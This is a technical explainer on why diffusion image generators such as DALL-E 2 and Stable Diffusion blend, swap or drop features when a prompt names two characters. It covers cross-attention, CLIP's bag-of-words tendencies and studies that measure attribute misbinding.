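# Why image generators blend two named characters in one picture

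## How an image generator turns two names into one picture

A text-to-image generator, such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. These programs have trouble with prompts that name two characters. Given "Batman and Superman shaking hands", a generator may draw both men correctly, but it may also put Superman's emblem on Batman or draw a single man who combines features of both.

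Here, a named character is a person or fictional figure identified in the prompt only by name. The prompt doesn't include the words "cowl" or "red cape", so the model has to supply those features from its training and then put each one on the right character. Researchers call this second step attribute binding, and they call a failure at it misbinding.

The handshake can go wrong in five ways. In *blending*, one figure has features of both heroes, such as Batman's cowl and Superman's S; in the extreme case, this hybrid is the only man in the picture. In a *swap*, there are two men, but they have exchanged features, so the man in the cowl wears the S and the bare-faced man wears the bat emblem. In *dominance*, one character's features appear on every figure, so two Batmans shake hands. In *neglect*, one character is missing, so Batman stands alone. In *drift*, the second man becomes a bland,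 handsome man in something blue, who no longer looks like Superman but doesn't look any more like Batman either.

Four of these names follow *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which defined them for photographs of people given to the model along with the prompt. It counts them by measuring whether each drawn person has moved closer to the wrong original. Neglect comes from older work on text prompts. *Be Yourself* (Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) lists it beside "subject fusion", the merging of several subjects into one larger one, which counts as blending here. The categories overlap a little, since a picture of two Batmans also lacks a Superman, but the difference between drift and blending matters for everything that follows. Drift can happen because the model never learned the character properly, while blending requires that something about one character reached the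 other. That movement inside the model is called leakage.

Early Stable Diffusion usually failed to draw two named subjects correctly. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested version 1.4 on 400 prompts, each naming two of 17 animals in the form "a cat and a dog". Both animals appeared unmixed in 12.25% of the pictures. Another 20.25% contained a mixture, and the remaining 67.5% lacked at least one of the animals. These percentages are approximate, because an object detector sorted the pictures and agreed with human judges only 81% of the time. The test didn't include superheroes, but cats and dogs are about as well known as any subject, so unfamiliar subjects are a poor explanation for the failures.

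### Words, noise and steps

The generator first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate network, the text encoder, turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "Superman" varies from prompt to prompt. In CLIP's encoder, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it. In "Batman and Superman", the vector for "Superman" therefore includes information from "Batman", but not the reverse.

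The picture itself begins as noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the design behind Stable Diffusion. One network, an autoencoder, compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can turn the grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so each cell stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. During training, the software compresses a captioned picture, adds a random amount of noise to the latent, and has a second network predict the noise. The training adjusts that network to make this error small:

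$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2$$

Here ε is the noise that the software added, z_t is the noisy latent, t indicates how noisy it is, and τ(y) is the encoded caption. The network's prediction of ε is ε_θ. The caption helps because the network can distinguish noise from Batman more easily when the caption mentions him.

To make a new picture, the program runs this in reverse. It fills the latent with random numbers, has the network predict the noise, subtracts part of the prediction, and repeats for a few dozen steps or many more. Then the autoencoder turns the cleaned latent into pixels. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. The same prompt and seed give the same picture, and a different seed gives another one, often a very different one. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), Hertz, Mokady and colleagues kept the seed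 and changed only one word, turning a lemon cake into other cakes, and even then the layout changed almost completely. They also observed that the early steps settle the structure of the image. In the handshake picture, the number of men and their positions are therefore mostly fixed while the latent is still close to noise, before details such as an emblem or a jaw appear. Because results vary so much with the seed, one bad picture proves very little, and a fair test needs many seeds.

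One more step makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with models that draw a requested class of thing, such as a breed of dog. They removed the class label from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without one. The developers of Stable Diffusion did the same with captions, dropping 10% of them in the final rounds of training. At every step of generation the program makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

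$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

The condition c is the prompt, and w sets the guidance strength. The right-hand side equals the prediction without the prompt plus (1 + w) times the difference the prompt makes. A common setting in Stable Diffusion, 7.5, corresponds to w = 6.5. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans showed that stronger guidance pushes samples away from the other classes and packs them into a smaller region, so pictures become more typical and less varied.

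When the prompt names only Batman, guidance makes the picture look more like Batman, which is what the user wants. With two names, the formula is less helpful because c is the whole prompt, with no separate terms for "Batman, on the left" and "Superman, on the right". If the network's prediction already puts a trace of the bat emblem on both chests, guidance will strengthen it on both.

### Attention

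What connects a particular word to a particular part of the picture is an operation called attention, which the network performs in many of its layers at every step:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In cross-attention, the form that brings in the prompt, Q (the queries) has one row for each image patch, computed by multiplying the patch's current features by a learned matrix. K (the keys) and V (the values) have one row for each token, computed from the token's embedding with two more learned matrices. Multiplying Q by K transposed gives a score for each patch and token, which is high when their vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by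 raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Multiplying by V then gives each patch a weighted average of the tokens' values. Hertz and colleagues plotted these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, and the patches that formed the bear had high weights for the word "bear".

A patch on the left man's chest might have scores, after the division by √d, of 2.0 for "Batman" and 1.6 for "Superman". (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores all other tokens.) Since e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^1.6 is 4.95, the weights are 7.39/12.34 and 4.95/12.34, or about 0.60 and 0.40, so the patch receives a mixture of both characters. If the scores were 4.0 and 0 instead, the weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02, and the patch would receive almost nothing from "Superman".

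The mixture depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.6 also give 0.60 and 0.40, so a patch can match both names very strongly and still be just as mixed. A 60/40 mixture at one layer doesn't produce a 60/40 blend in the picture, because real layers run several sets of scores in parallel, later layers rework the result, and the process repeats at the next step. The characters blend if the mixture persists through these stages.

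A patch can mix the two characters even when it gives nearly all its weight to one name, because the embeddings may already be mixed. As a crude example, suppose a fifth of the "Superman" vector is really Batman. A patch that gives "Superman" a weight of 0.98 and "Batman" 0.02 still receives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 22% Batman.

There is decent evidence that the encoder contributes something like this. Chen and colleagues ran their animal prompts in both orders, with the same seeds. In the original order, the first-named animal appeared without the other in 46% of pictures and the second-named in 20%. After they reversed the order, the animal now named first appeared alone in 47% and the other in 21.75%. Cross-attention sums over tokens, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so any effect of word order has to come from the text encoder. The one-way mixing is the obvious candidate,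 but the encoder also adds position information to every token, and reversing the order alone can't separate the two effects.

They then tried replacing the second animal's vector with a clean one, computed from a prompt that named only that animal. The bias towards the first animal shrank, but mixtures fell only from 20.25% to 17.25% of pictures, and pictures with both animals fell from 12.25% to 7%. So a contaminated embedding explains at most a modest part of the blending.

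### How the figures affect each other

Features can also pass from one figure to the other without going through the text. Self-attention uses the same formula, but Q, K and V all come from the image patches, so each patch takes a weighted average over all the patches. The network needs this to match a man's left glove to his right one and to light both men from the same side. But the scores depend on resemblance, and a patch on Batman's glove resembles a patch on Superman's hand, so features can pass between them.

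Dahary and colleagues showed this in Stable Diffusion with a crab and a frog. Part of the attention from patches on one animal's eye and leg went to the other animal's eye and leg, and in the finished picture both animals had a crab's colour and a frog's toe pads. Resemblance causes trouble in cross-attention too. Even when the researchers generated a hamster and a squirrel in separate pictures, the queries for the two animals were hard to tell apart, and similar queries produce similar weights over the words.

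*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) provides a smaller piece of evidence for human figures, and its example of a failure is a hybrid of a pirate and another man. With two subjects in the picture, a subject's patches responded slightly more to each patch of the other subject than to each patch of the background (0.1168 against 0.1037). With three subjects the gap was wider (0.1360 against 0.1001). This modest correlation shows that the figures draw on one another, but it is an inference that this produces hybrids. If the account is right, Batman and Superman should blend easily, because both are broad-shouldered men with a cape, boots and a chest emblem, so nearly every patch on one has a close counterpart on the other.

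Forbidding all attention between the two men would be a mistake for this prompt, because their hands have to meet. In *DeLeaker*, Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025) point out that attention between subjects carries shared actions and poses as well as unwanted features, and their method removes only the strongest part of the attention between patches. They worked mainly on FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model which, like Stable Diffusion 3, uses joint attention, a single operation over text tokens and image patches. Leakage persists in this newer design. They collected 1,130 FLUX pictures that show it, such as a horse with a cow's ears and mouth, but they kept only pictures with visible leakage, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common it is. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) extends the attention explanation to models that generate video with sound, where leakage can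 also pass between the images and the sound.

### What a name stands for

Much of the research on misbinding uses prompts such as "a red cube and a blue sphere", which state the features of each object. If the sphere comes out red, the word "red" has acted on the wrong patches, and one can look up the weights for that word to see which patches it acted on. The name "Batman" stands for a cowl with pointed ears, a cape, a grey or black suit, an emblem, a square jaw, and perhaps a city at night, but the prompt lists none of these features.

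In the attention formula, a token has a single value vector within one layer and one step, and every patch that gives weight to the token receives a share of that vector. The vector's effect depends on the patch, so it can produce ears at the top of the head and an emblem on the chest. If all of Superman's patches take in a little Batman, the result can therefore be a clean Superman with the wrong emblem rather than an even blur, because the chest was the only place where the mixture was enough to change the picture. A user can't correct this by moving the word "emblem", because the prompt doesn't contain it.

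The bundles are also easy to trigger by accident. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) tested 11 diffusion models and found that the word "bat" often produced Batman, and "stitch" frequently produced the cartoon character. Descriptions that don't name a character can trigger them too. Most of the models tested in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) drew Nintendo's Mario for "video game plumber". A muscular man in a cape with an emblem on his chest is a fair description of either hero, which may make it easier for the wrong one to appear, but neither study tested this with a pair of characters.

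A model can learn the appearance that goes with a name well, badly, or not at all. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had four models, two from the Stable Diffusion XL family and two from FLUX, draw 1,269 public figures by name, four pictures each, and compared the faces with real photographs. They did the same with invented near-copies of the names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model has learned a name well, the four faces resemble one another and the real person. When the name is unfamiliar, the model makes up a different plausible face for each seed. Likeness correlated moderately with fame, measured by Wikipedia page views (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). FLUX has a reputation for drawing celebrities poorly, and users have speculated that its developers removed personal names from the training captions.

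The comparison covered only the faces of real people drawn one at a time, and a cartoon hero in a fixed costume may well be easier to learn. Even so, if the man beside Batman in a failed handshake has a stranger's face, the result suggests first prompting for "Superman" alone, with several seeds, to see whether the stranger appears there too.

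## 2022: DALL-E 2 and the red and blue cubes

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in April 2022, blended characters that it could draw well enough one at a time. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the user Swimmer963 found that the program could draw Captain America and Iron Man separately but blended them when the prompt named both. Swimmer963 guessed that it worked from "two characters" and a separate list of traits, which it assigned mostly at random. Pairs that differed in a single trait, such as red hair and blue hair, came out better. This is weak evidence that DALL-E 2 could match traits to characters, because random assignment would also succeed when it doesn't matter which of two otherwise unspecified people gets the red hair. *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* (2022) describes a similar failure with a roboticist who wanted a picture of herself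 with a robot. DALL-E 2 sometimes turned the woman into a robot or gave her robot arms. Neither author counted the failures.

OpenAI researchers had already reported a simpler version of the problem in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes DALL-E 2's design. They gave the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" to their new model and to GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator, and the new model had more trouble putting the right colour on the right cube. They showed sample pictures for this one prompt and gave no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. In a broader comparison, human raters saw a caption with one picture from each model and chose the better match. They preferred the new model's picture 45.3% of the time, only slightly less often than GLIDE's.

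### One vector for the whole picture

The two models differ in how the caption reaches the picture. GLIDE's diffusion model works from the caption directly. DALL-E 2 goes through CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images and reduces a whole caption or a whole picture to a single vector. A network called the prior takes the caption and predicts the CLIP vector that a matching picture would have. A second network, the decoder, is a diffusion model that draws a small picture from that vector, and two more networks enlarge it. One vector therefore has to carry both cubes, both colours and the arrangement. (Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, but it takes one vector per token from the text encoder and no image vector.)

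The decoder also received the caption, by the same route as in GLIDE. Ramesh and colleagues kept this route hoping it would supply the binding that CLIP missed, but found that it helped little. This may be because they removed the caption from half of the training examples and the CLIP vector from only a tenth, so the decoder had more practice in relying on the vector.

Ramesh and colleagues also computed the CLIP vectors of existing pictures and had the decoder rebuild the pictures from them, without a prompt. In two of the three examples they showed, the rebuilt picture mixed up the colours of two objects, and in the third the relative sizes were wrong. Misreading a prompt can't explain these errors. They suspected that the vector didn't record which colour belonged to which object, though the decoder may instead have failed to extract that information.

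### What CLIP's training rewards

The suspicion rests on how OpenAI trained CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, which was slow. A simpler model that predicted only which words appeared, in any order, learned to recognise objects three times faster. Training a model to match pictures with captions instead was another four times more efficient, and they used this method for CLIP.

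In the matching task, the software takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions, and CLIP has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. The score s_ij is the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j (how closely their vectors point the same way), multiplied by a learned number of at most 100. The loss for picture i is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

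This is small when the picture's own caption scores far above the others. CLIP's training adds the same loss for each caption over all the pictures. Consider a batch with these four captions:

1. a red cube on top of a blue cube
2. a brown dog on a beach
3. a bowl of tomato soup
4. a bicycle against a brick wall

Only one caption mentions cubes, so the encoder can match the picture of the cubes without using the colours or their order. Suppose the picture's similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of the other three captions (invented numbers). Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 30 and 20. The loss is then log(1 + 3e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.0001, so learning which cube is red could reduce it by almost nothing.

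If a picture of "a blue cube on top of a red cube" replaces the bicycle, the new caption has the same words as the first, so an encoder that ignores word order gives both a score of 30. The loss rises to log 2, about 0.69, which is some 5,000 times larger, and training now pushes the encoder hard towards telling the two apart.

Such a batch is very rare. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. If the 400 million pairs included 100 reversed versions of a given caption, which seems generous, a random batch would contain one of them less than 1% of the time. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved a version of this argument for a simplified task with one wrong caption per picture. Let π be the share of wrong captions that contain exactly the same words as the right one. A model that ignores which attribute belongs to which object then has a loss at most about π log 2 higher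 than a model that pairs them correctly. At π = 1/10,000 that is 0.00007. Getting every pairing backwards also raises the loss only slightly, by an amount roughly proportional to π. The model with the lowest possible loss does bind correctly, but training pushes only weakly toward it.

Names probably create even less of this pressure than colours do. "Superman and Batman shaking hands" describes the same picture as "Batman and Superman shaking hands", so swapping the names doesn't produce a wrong caption to learn from. Training would penalise a misplaced emblem only if the batch included a picture of Batman wearing the S, with a matching caption. This is an inference from the training task, as these works tested only objects and their attributes.

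### Tests of the bag-of-words idea

A bag-of-words model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and three related models behave this way. They cropped labelled photographs to show two objects and had each model choose between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same phrase with its adjectives swapped. Guessing would give 50%. Over 28,748 cases, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%.

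BLIP's training included wrong captions chosen for their similarity to the right one, which fits the explanation above. But BLIP still made errors, such as giving "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% over the correct caption.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured how well a model can match captions to photographs without word order. Among the captions for 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, CLIP ranked a correct one first for 50.3% of the photographs. This fell to 34.1% when they scrambled all the words in every caption, and to 42.0% when they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, the kind of change that moves a colour to the wrong object. CLIP therefore does use word order, since its score fell by about a third without it, but it can do most of the matching from the words alone.

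In their most direct test, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and added captions with parts swapped and pictures that closely resemble each other, which ordinary batches lack. Accuracy on the attribute test rose from 62% to 71%. On a companion test of relations such as "the horse is eating the grass", average accuracy across relations rose from 59% to 80%, while fine-tuning on COCO without the additions reached only 64%. The added examples therefore produced most of the gain on the relations test, as the account of CLIP's incentives predicts.

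These tests measure matching and involve no image generation. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) examined pictures generated by DALL-E 2, 12 for each prompt. Its first 17 prompts each contained a word with two meanings. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 pictures, and across all 17 prompts both meanings appeared about 80% of the time.

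Each of the other prompts had a control that differed by a word or two. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 pictures, and "a fish and an ingot" never did. Over six such pairs, the unwanted feature appeared in 97.2% of the pictures for the test prompts and 15.2% for the controls. In ten more pairs, which tested whether one named thing could change another without an adjective, the rates were 92.5% and 6.6%.

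The prompt closest to two named characters is "an armadillo and an elephant". In all 12 pictures, the elephant took on features of the armadillo. This happened in none of the pictures for the control prompt, "a rhino and an elephant". The control shows that DALL-E 2 doesn't normally draw armadillo-like elephants, but it leaves open whether the rhino and the elephant mixed with each other, which would be harder to see. Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke the fault, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

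Describing a thing instead of naming it didn't avoid the problem. For "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew both a bird and a construction crane in all 12 pictures, although the word "crane" wasn't in the prompt. It never drew both for "a bird and a construction site". Similarly, "video game plumber" still produces Mario in many models.

### Whether the information is missing

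Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, dispute that CLIP discards the pairing. They first reproduced the failure on three sets of computer-generated scenes, where CLIP chose the true caption over the reversed one 50% to 56% of the time. They then tested each encoder separately. For each kind of object, such as a cube, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour from the vector of a scene or caption with two objects. A linear classifier only adds up the vector's numbers with fixed weights, so it can succeed only if the vector already contains the answer in a simple form. In one set of scenes, with eight possible colours and combinations that the classifier hadn't seen in training, it was right 96% of the time for pictures and 100% for captions.

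Random guessing would give 12%, but that is too easy a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register which colours were present without linking them to objects, and classifiers using those encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. A classifier that knew the two colours but not which object had which should be right about half the time, so these controls may have kept some of the pairing by accident. CLIP still scored higher than the controls, clearly for pictures and less clearly for captions.

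On this account, both encoders record which object is red, but in different ways, so comparing their vectors directly misses it. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged, trained a single matrix with reversed captions, and multiplied the text vectors by it. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on new scenes, but only from 63% to 69% on the photographs from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test.

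*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) offers a reason for the mismatch. CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately a sum of vectors, one per object, but CLIP doesn't build the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube" by any simple rule. The image and text encoders therefore struggle to learn the same rule, and neither generalizes well to new objects. Lack of room in the vectors is an unlikely cause, because Lo found that 18 existing text encoders place a caption and its reversed version only 25% to 35% as far apart as the geometry allows.

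For image generation, these findings weaken the original argument. A generator is a large trained network that receives CLIP's vectors rather than choosing between captions, and in principle it could learn to extract whatever a linear classifier can. If the image vectors in DALL-E 2 resembled those that Koishigarina and colleagues studied, the decoder was partly responsible for the miscoloured reconstructions.

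The text vectors do matter, though. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.38 on a test of colour binding, and *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) raised the score to 0.54 by modifying the vectors from CLIP. *TIE* (2026) found that attention between an adjective and a noun in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder reflects whether they belong together. Similarities between the final token vectors, which a generator normally receives, don't clearly measure this.

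### The suspect at the end of 2022

In 2022 the main suspected cause was the text representation. A reply to Swimmer963's post, also published as *image scaling works*, argued that CLIP had given DALL-E 2's decoder "the wrong blueprint", because CLIP's training rarely included the same objects in two different arrangements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues noted that Imagen, a Google generator from the same year, did better on prompts with several objects and attributes, and speculated that the reason was its text encoder, the language model T5. Rassin and colleagues left open whether the fault lay in the text encoding, the generator or both, because they had no access to DALL-E 2's code.

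Later generators have stronger text encoders, which should have fixed most of the problem if the suspicion was right, but they still make this kind of mistake. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) asked Sana, which encodes the prompt with a large language model, for a blue banana and a green vase. It produced a yellow banana and a blue vase.

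## 2022 and 2023: celebrities and superheroes in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion to the public in 2022, so outsiders could study it in ways that OpenAI didn't allow with DALL-E 2. They could also run it as often as they liked, and many people asked it for two celebrities or two superheroes in one picture.

Counts of how often this failed are rare. In *Text-image guided Diffusion Model for generating Deepfake celebrity interactions*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2023) generated ten pictures from the prompt "a picture of Obama chatting with Jackie Chan". In six of them the faces had fused, and the two men looked much alike. Jackie Chan's features dominated in both faces, with some of Obama's blended in.

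With only ten pictures, a result of six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The test also used a single prompt, and the researchers, who were presenting a system of their own, judged the pictures themselves. They counted only fused faces, so the other four pictures may have had other faults. The dominance of Chan's features is a little surprising, because the prompt named Obama first. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew cats, dogs and other animals in pairs, the animal named first usually came out better.

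Stable Diffusion can draw some pairs of named people without blending them. Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, collected about 1,500 celebrity names and tried each in three prompts, one of which described the person talking with Barack Obama. They kept the 691 names (46%) for which Stable Diffusion drew the right person and could show them interacting with another celebrity. The other names didn't necessarily blend with Obama, because a name also failed if the model had never learned the face. Yuan and colleagues also report that Stable Diffusion could draw "Barack Obama and Anne Hathaway are shaking hands". That pair may have come out better than Obama and Jackie Chan because Obama looks less like Hathaway than like Chan, but two pairs are too few to tell.

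The evidence on superheroes comes mostly from users. *Basic Poses*, a guide for people who use the model-sharing site Civitai, includes a prompt for Batman facing Spider-Man on a rooftop, which gave Spider-Man Batman's horns and nose. When the prompt had both men kneel, Spider-Man turned into a second Batman. The guide then raised the weight of "spiderman", a setting that strengthens one part of the prompt. At 1.1 a small horn remained, and at 1.2 it was gone, although these prompts also had Spider-Man standing again. Adding the Hulk produced two Spider-Men, one wearing Batman's belt, and a greenish Batman.

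A sequel to *Basic Poses* attributes this to "training bias", meaning that a character takes over if the model saw more pictures of him in training or if his features are more distinctive. The guide doesn't test this hypothesis. It shows one picture per prompt, and changing the seed alone can change a picture that much. For comparison, it includes a prompt for three kneeling men that caused no trouble, but nobody can notice the men swapping features if the prompt doesn't give them any distinguishing ones.

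A second Batman can also appear because the picture is too large. A reader of Stable Diffusion Art's *Common problems in AI images and how to fix them* complained that "Batman fighting deathstroke" gave two Batmans, and the reply was that the resolution was probably too high. The first Stable Diffusion models work best at 512 pixels and tend to repeat the subject in larger pictures. If two Batmans still appear when a user prompts for Batman alone at the same size, the mention of Deathstroke isn't the cause.

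The problem persisted in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the larger 2023 version. Its developers say in a list of limitations, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Understanding the Limitations of SDXL in Image Generation*, that the model sometimes suffers from "two concepts bleeding into one another".

Several things might make two named characters harder to generate together than a dog and a bench. The characters may be too similar in kind or outline. The prompt contains no words for their features, so the model has nothing to attach to the right figure. One character may be much more common in the training data than the other, or the data may contain few pictures of the two together.

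### Subjects of the same kind

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, tested the effect of similarity in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They first needed a way to see which part of a picture each word affects. Their method, DAAM, starts from the cross-attention weights. The network produces a separate grid of weights for every word, in each layer, at each step, and in each attention head (one of the several sets of scores that run in parallel). The grids differ in size, so the software enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up:

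$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\,l,\,h} \tilde{F}_{t,l,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here F̃ is the enlarged weight of word k at position (x, y), for step t, layer l and head h. The total D is a heat map of the word. To get a sharp outline, the researchers kept only the positions where D was at least 40% of its highest value.

They checked the outlines against objects traced by hand in generated pictures. They measured the match by intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The average for common objects was about 65%, whereas marking the whole picture every time would have scored 20%. The heat maps are therefore a fair but inexact guide to which part of the picture a noun affects.

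The main experiment tested cohyponyms, which are words for different things of the same kind, such as "giraffe" and "zebra" or the names of two superheroes. Tang and colleagues built 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra" from 28 everyday nouns, each with at least one cohyponym among the others. About half the prompts paired cohyponyms, and the rest paired unrelated things, such as a cake and a bus. They generated one picture per prompt, and three people marked which of the 28 things they saw in it. A picture counted as correct if it showed both requested things.

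Unrelated pairs came out correct 61% of the time and cohyponyms 52%, a statistically significant but modest difference. Even unrelated pairs failed 39% of the time, so similarity is only part of the problem.

The heat maps differed more, with the outlines of the two nouns overlapping by 46.7% on average for cohyponyms and 22.9% for unrelated pairs. Pictures with more overlap were also less often correct. When the overlap was 40% or less, 72% to 78% of the pictures were correct, depending on whether the nouns were cohyponyms. When it was 60% or more, only 10% to 36% were correct.

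Overlapping attention could be a result of the failures rather than their cause. If the generator has drawn only a zebra, the zebra is also the best match in the picture for "giraffe", so attention for both words will fall on the same animal. Testing whether the overlap causes the failures would require changing the attention during generation and seeing how the picture changes.

The experiment has two limitations as evidence about superheroes. The test may have missed some blending because the annotators recorded which things were present, so a giraffe with zebra stripes could have counted as both animals. Also, members of one category can have very different shapes, whereas Batman and Superman have nearly the same silhouette. If shape is what matters, the nine-point gap probably understates the problem for superheroes.

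### No words for the features

The prompt "Batman and Superman" doesn't specify who wears the cowl and who wears the S, which could make binding harder than it is for cubes with stated colours. No study discussed here tested this directly by comparing the two names with full descriptions of the same costumes over many seeds.

Indirect evidence suggests that describing each character's features does little to prevent blending, because the generator can also apply those descriptions to the wrong character. Tang and colleagues used the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", while holding the layout fixed. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to swap the colours of two objects when they tested it with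 *GenEval*, which measures how well generators follow prompts.

A name may even have an advantage, because it keeps the features together. In *MagicNaming*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied how SDXL represents celebrity names. They took the vectors that the text encoder produces for a name and inserted them into the encoded version of a different prompt, right after the start-of-text marker. The celebrity appeared in the new picture, doing what the new prompt described, and the name didn't have to replace a phrase such as "a man". Changing the rest of the prompt put the same person in another scene, and changing the name vectors left the scene intact.

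Zhao and colleagues conclude that names are separable from the rest of the prompt. They support this with example pictures, and they measured identity for only one person at a time. If the result holds, a generator could still blend two celebrities after receiving a clean, separate vector for each. This fits the earlier animal test, in which giving the second animal a clean vector reduced the mixtures only slightly. Features can also pass directly between image regions.

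Zhao and colleagues also averaged the name vectors of two people, in varying proportions, and SDXL drew a single person who looked partway between them. This invented person stayed recognisable from one picture to the next. Yuan and colleagues had found much the same in Stable Diffusion when they mixed the vectors of two names before the text encoder processed them.

The arithmetic of cross-attention makes this relevant to a two-name prompt. Suppose that a patch gives weight λ to the first name and 1 − λ to the second, and ignore all other words. The values come from the name vectors x₁ and x₂ through multiplication by a matrix W, so the patch receives

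$$\lambda W x_1 + (1-\lambda) W x_2 = W\big(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda) x_2\big)$$

The right-hand side is what the patch would receive if the prompt contained a single name whose vector was a mixture of the two. A patch that divides its attention between Obama and Jackie Chan therefore gets the same input, at that layer, as a patch drawing an invented person who is a blend of them. This would explain why the result is a plausible face rather than a mess. The explanation is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues didn't look at pictures with two names, and a real name usually takes up several tokens.

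### How often each character appears in training

The claim that the more common character wins has two parts. There is good evidence for the first, that the number of training pictures affects how well a model draws a character. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) examined three versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they searched the data for captions containing the name and used face recognition to estimate how many of the pictures really showed the person. They then generated 1,000 close-ups per name, compared these with the training pictures, and used an algorithm to find the number of training pictures at which the likeness jumps.

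For versions 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at about 364 pictures per celebrity and 234 per politician. For version 2.1, which had a larger training set and a different text encoder, the figures were 527 and 369. Verma and colleagues compared different people within one model because retraining a model with different numbers of pictures of the same person would have cost too much. Their thresholds are therefore estimates, but they matched human judgements in 82.5% of the cases tested.

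Below the threshold, the model will probably draw a stranger's face, which is drift, not blending. Alper and colleagues found that when a model hasn't learned two names that suggest similar people, the average faces it draws for them can be nearly identical. A prompt with two obscure names may therefore produce two men who look alike, which can be mistaken for blending even though nothing has leaked from one to the other.

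The other part of the claim is that the more common of two well-learned characters takes over. Batman and Spider-Man are presumably both far above any such threshold, so it can't be used to predict which will dominate. In a more relevant experiment, *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-generated scenes, which let them control the training data exactly. In one set of scenes, each picture contained a sphere and a cube in any of ten colours. The models received the two colours as simple codes rather than text, so CLIP was not involved.

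Jeong and colleagues made some sphere colours up to 7.5 times as common as the rarest. The models still put the right colours on the right objects more than 90% of the time, with as few as 2,000 training pictures. If unequal frequency alone caused features to cross over, the models should have mixed up the colours more often. But superheroes are much more complex than coloured spheres, and the imbalance in web data is far larger. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 pictures for Van Gogh and only a handful for some other names in their study.

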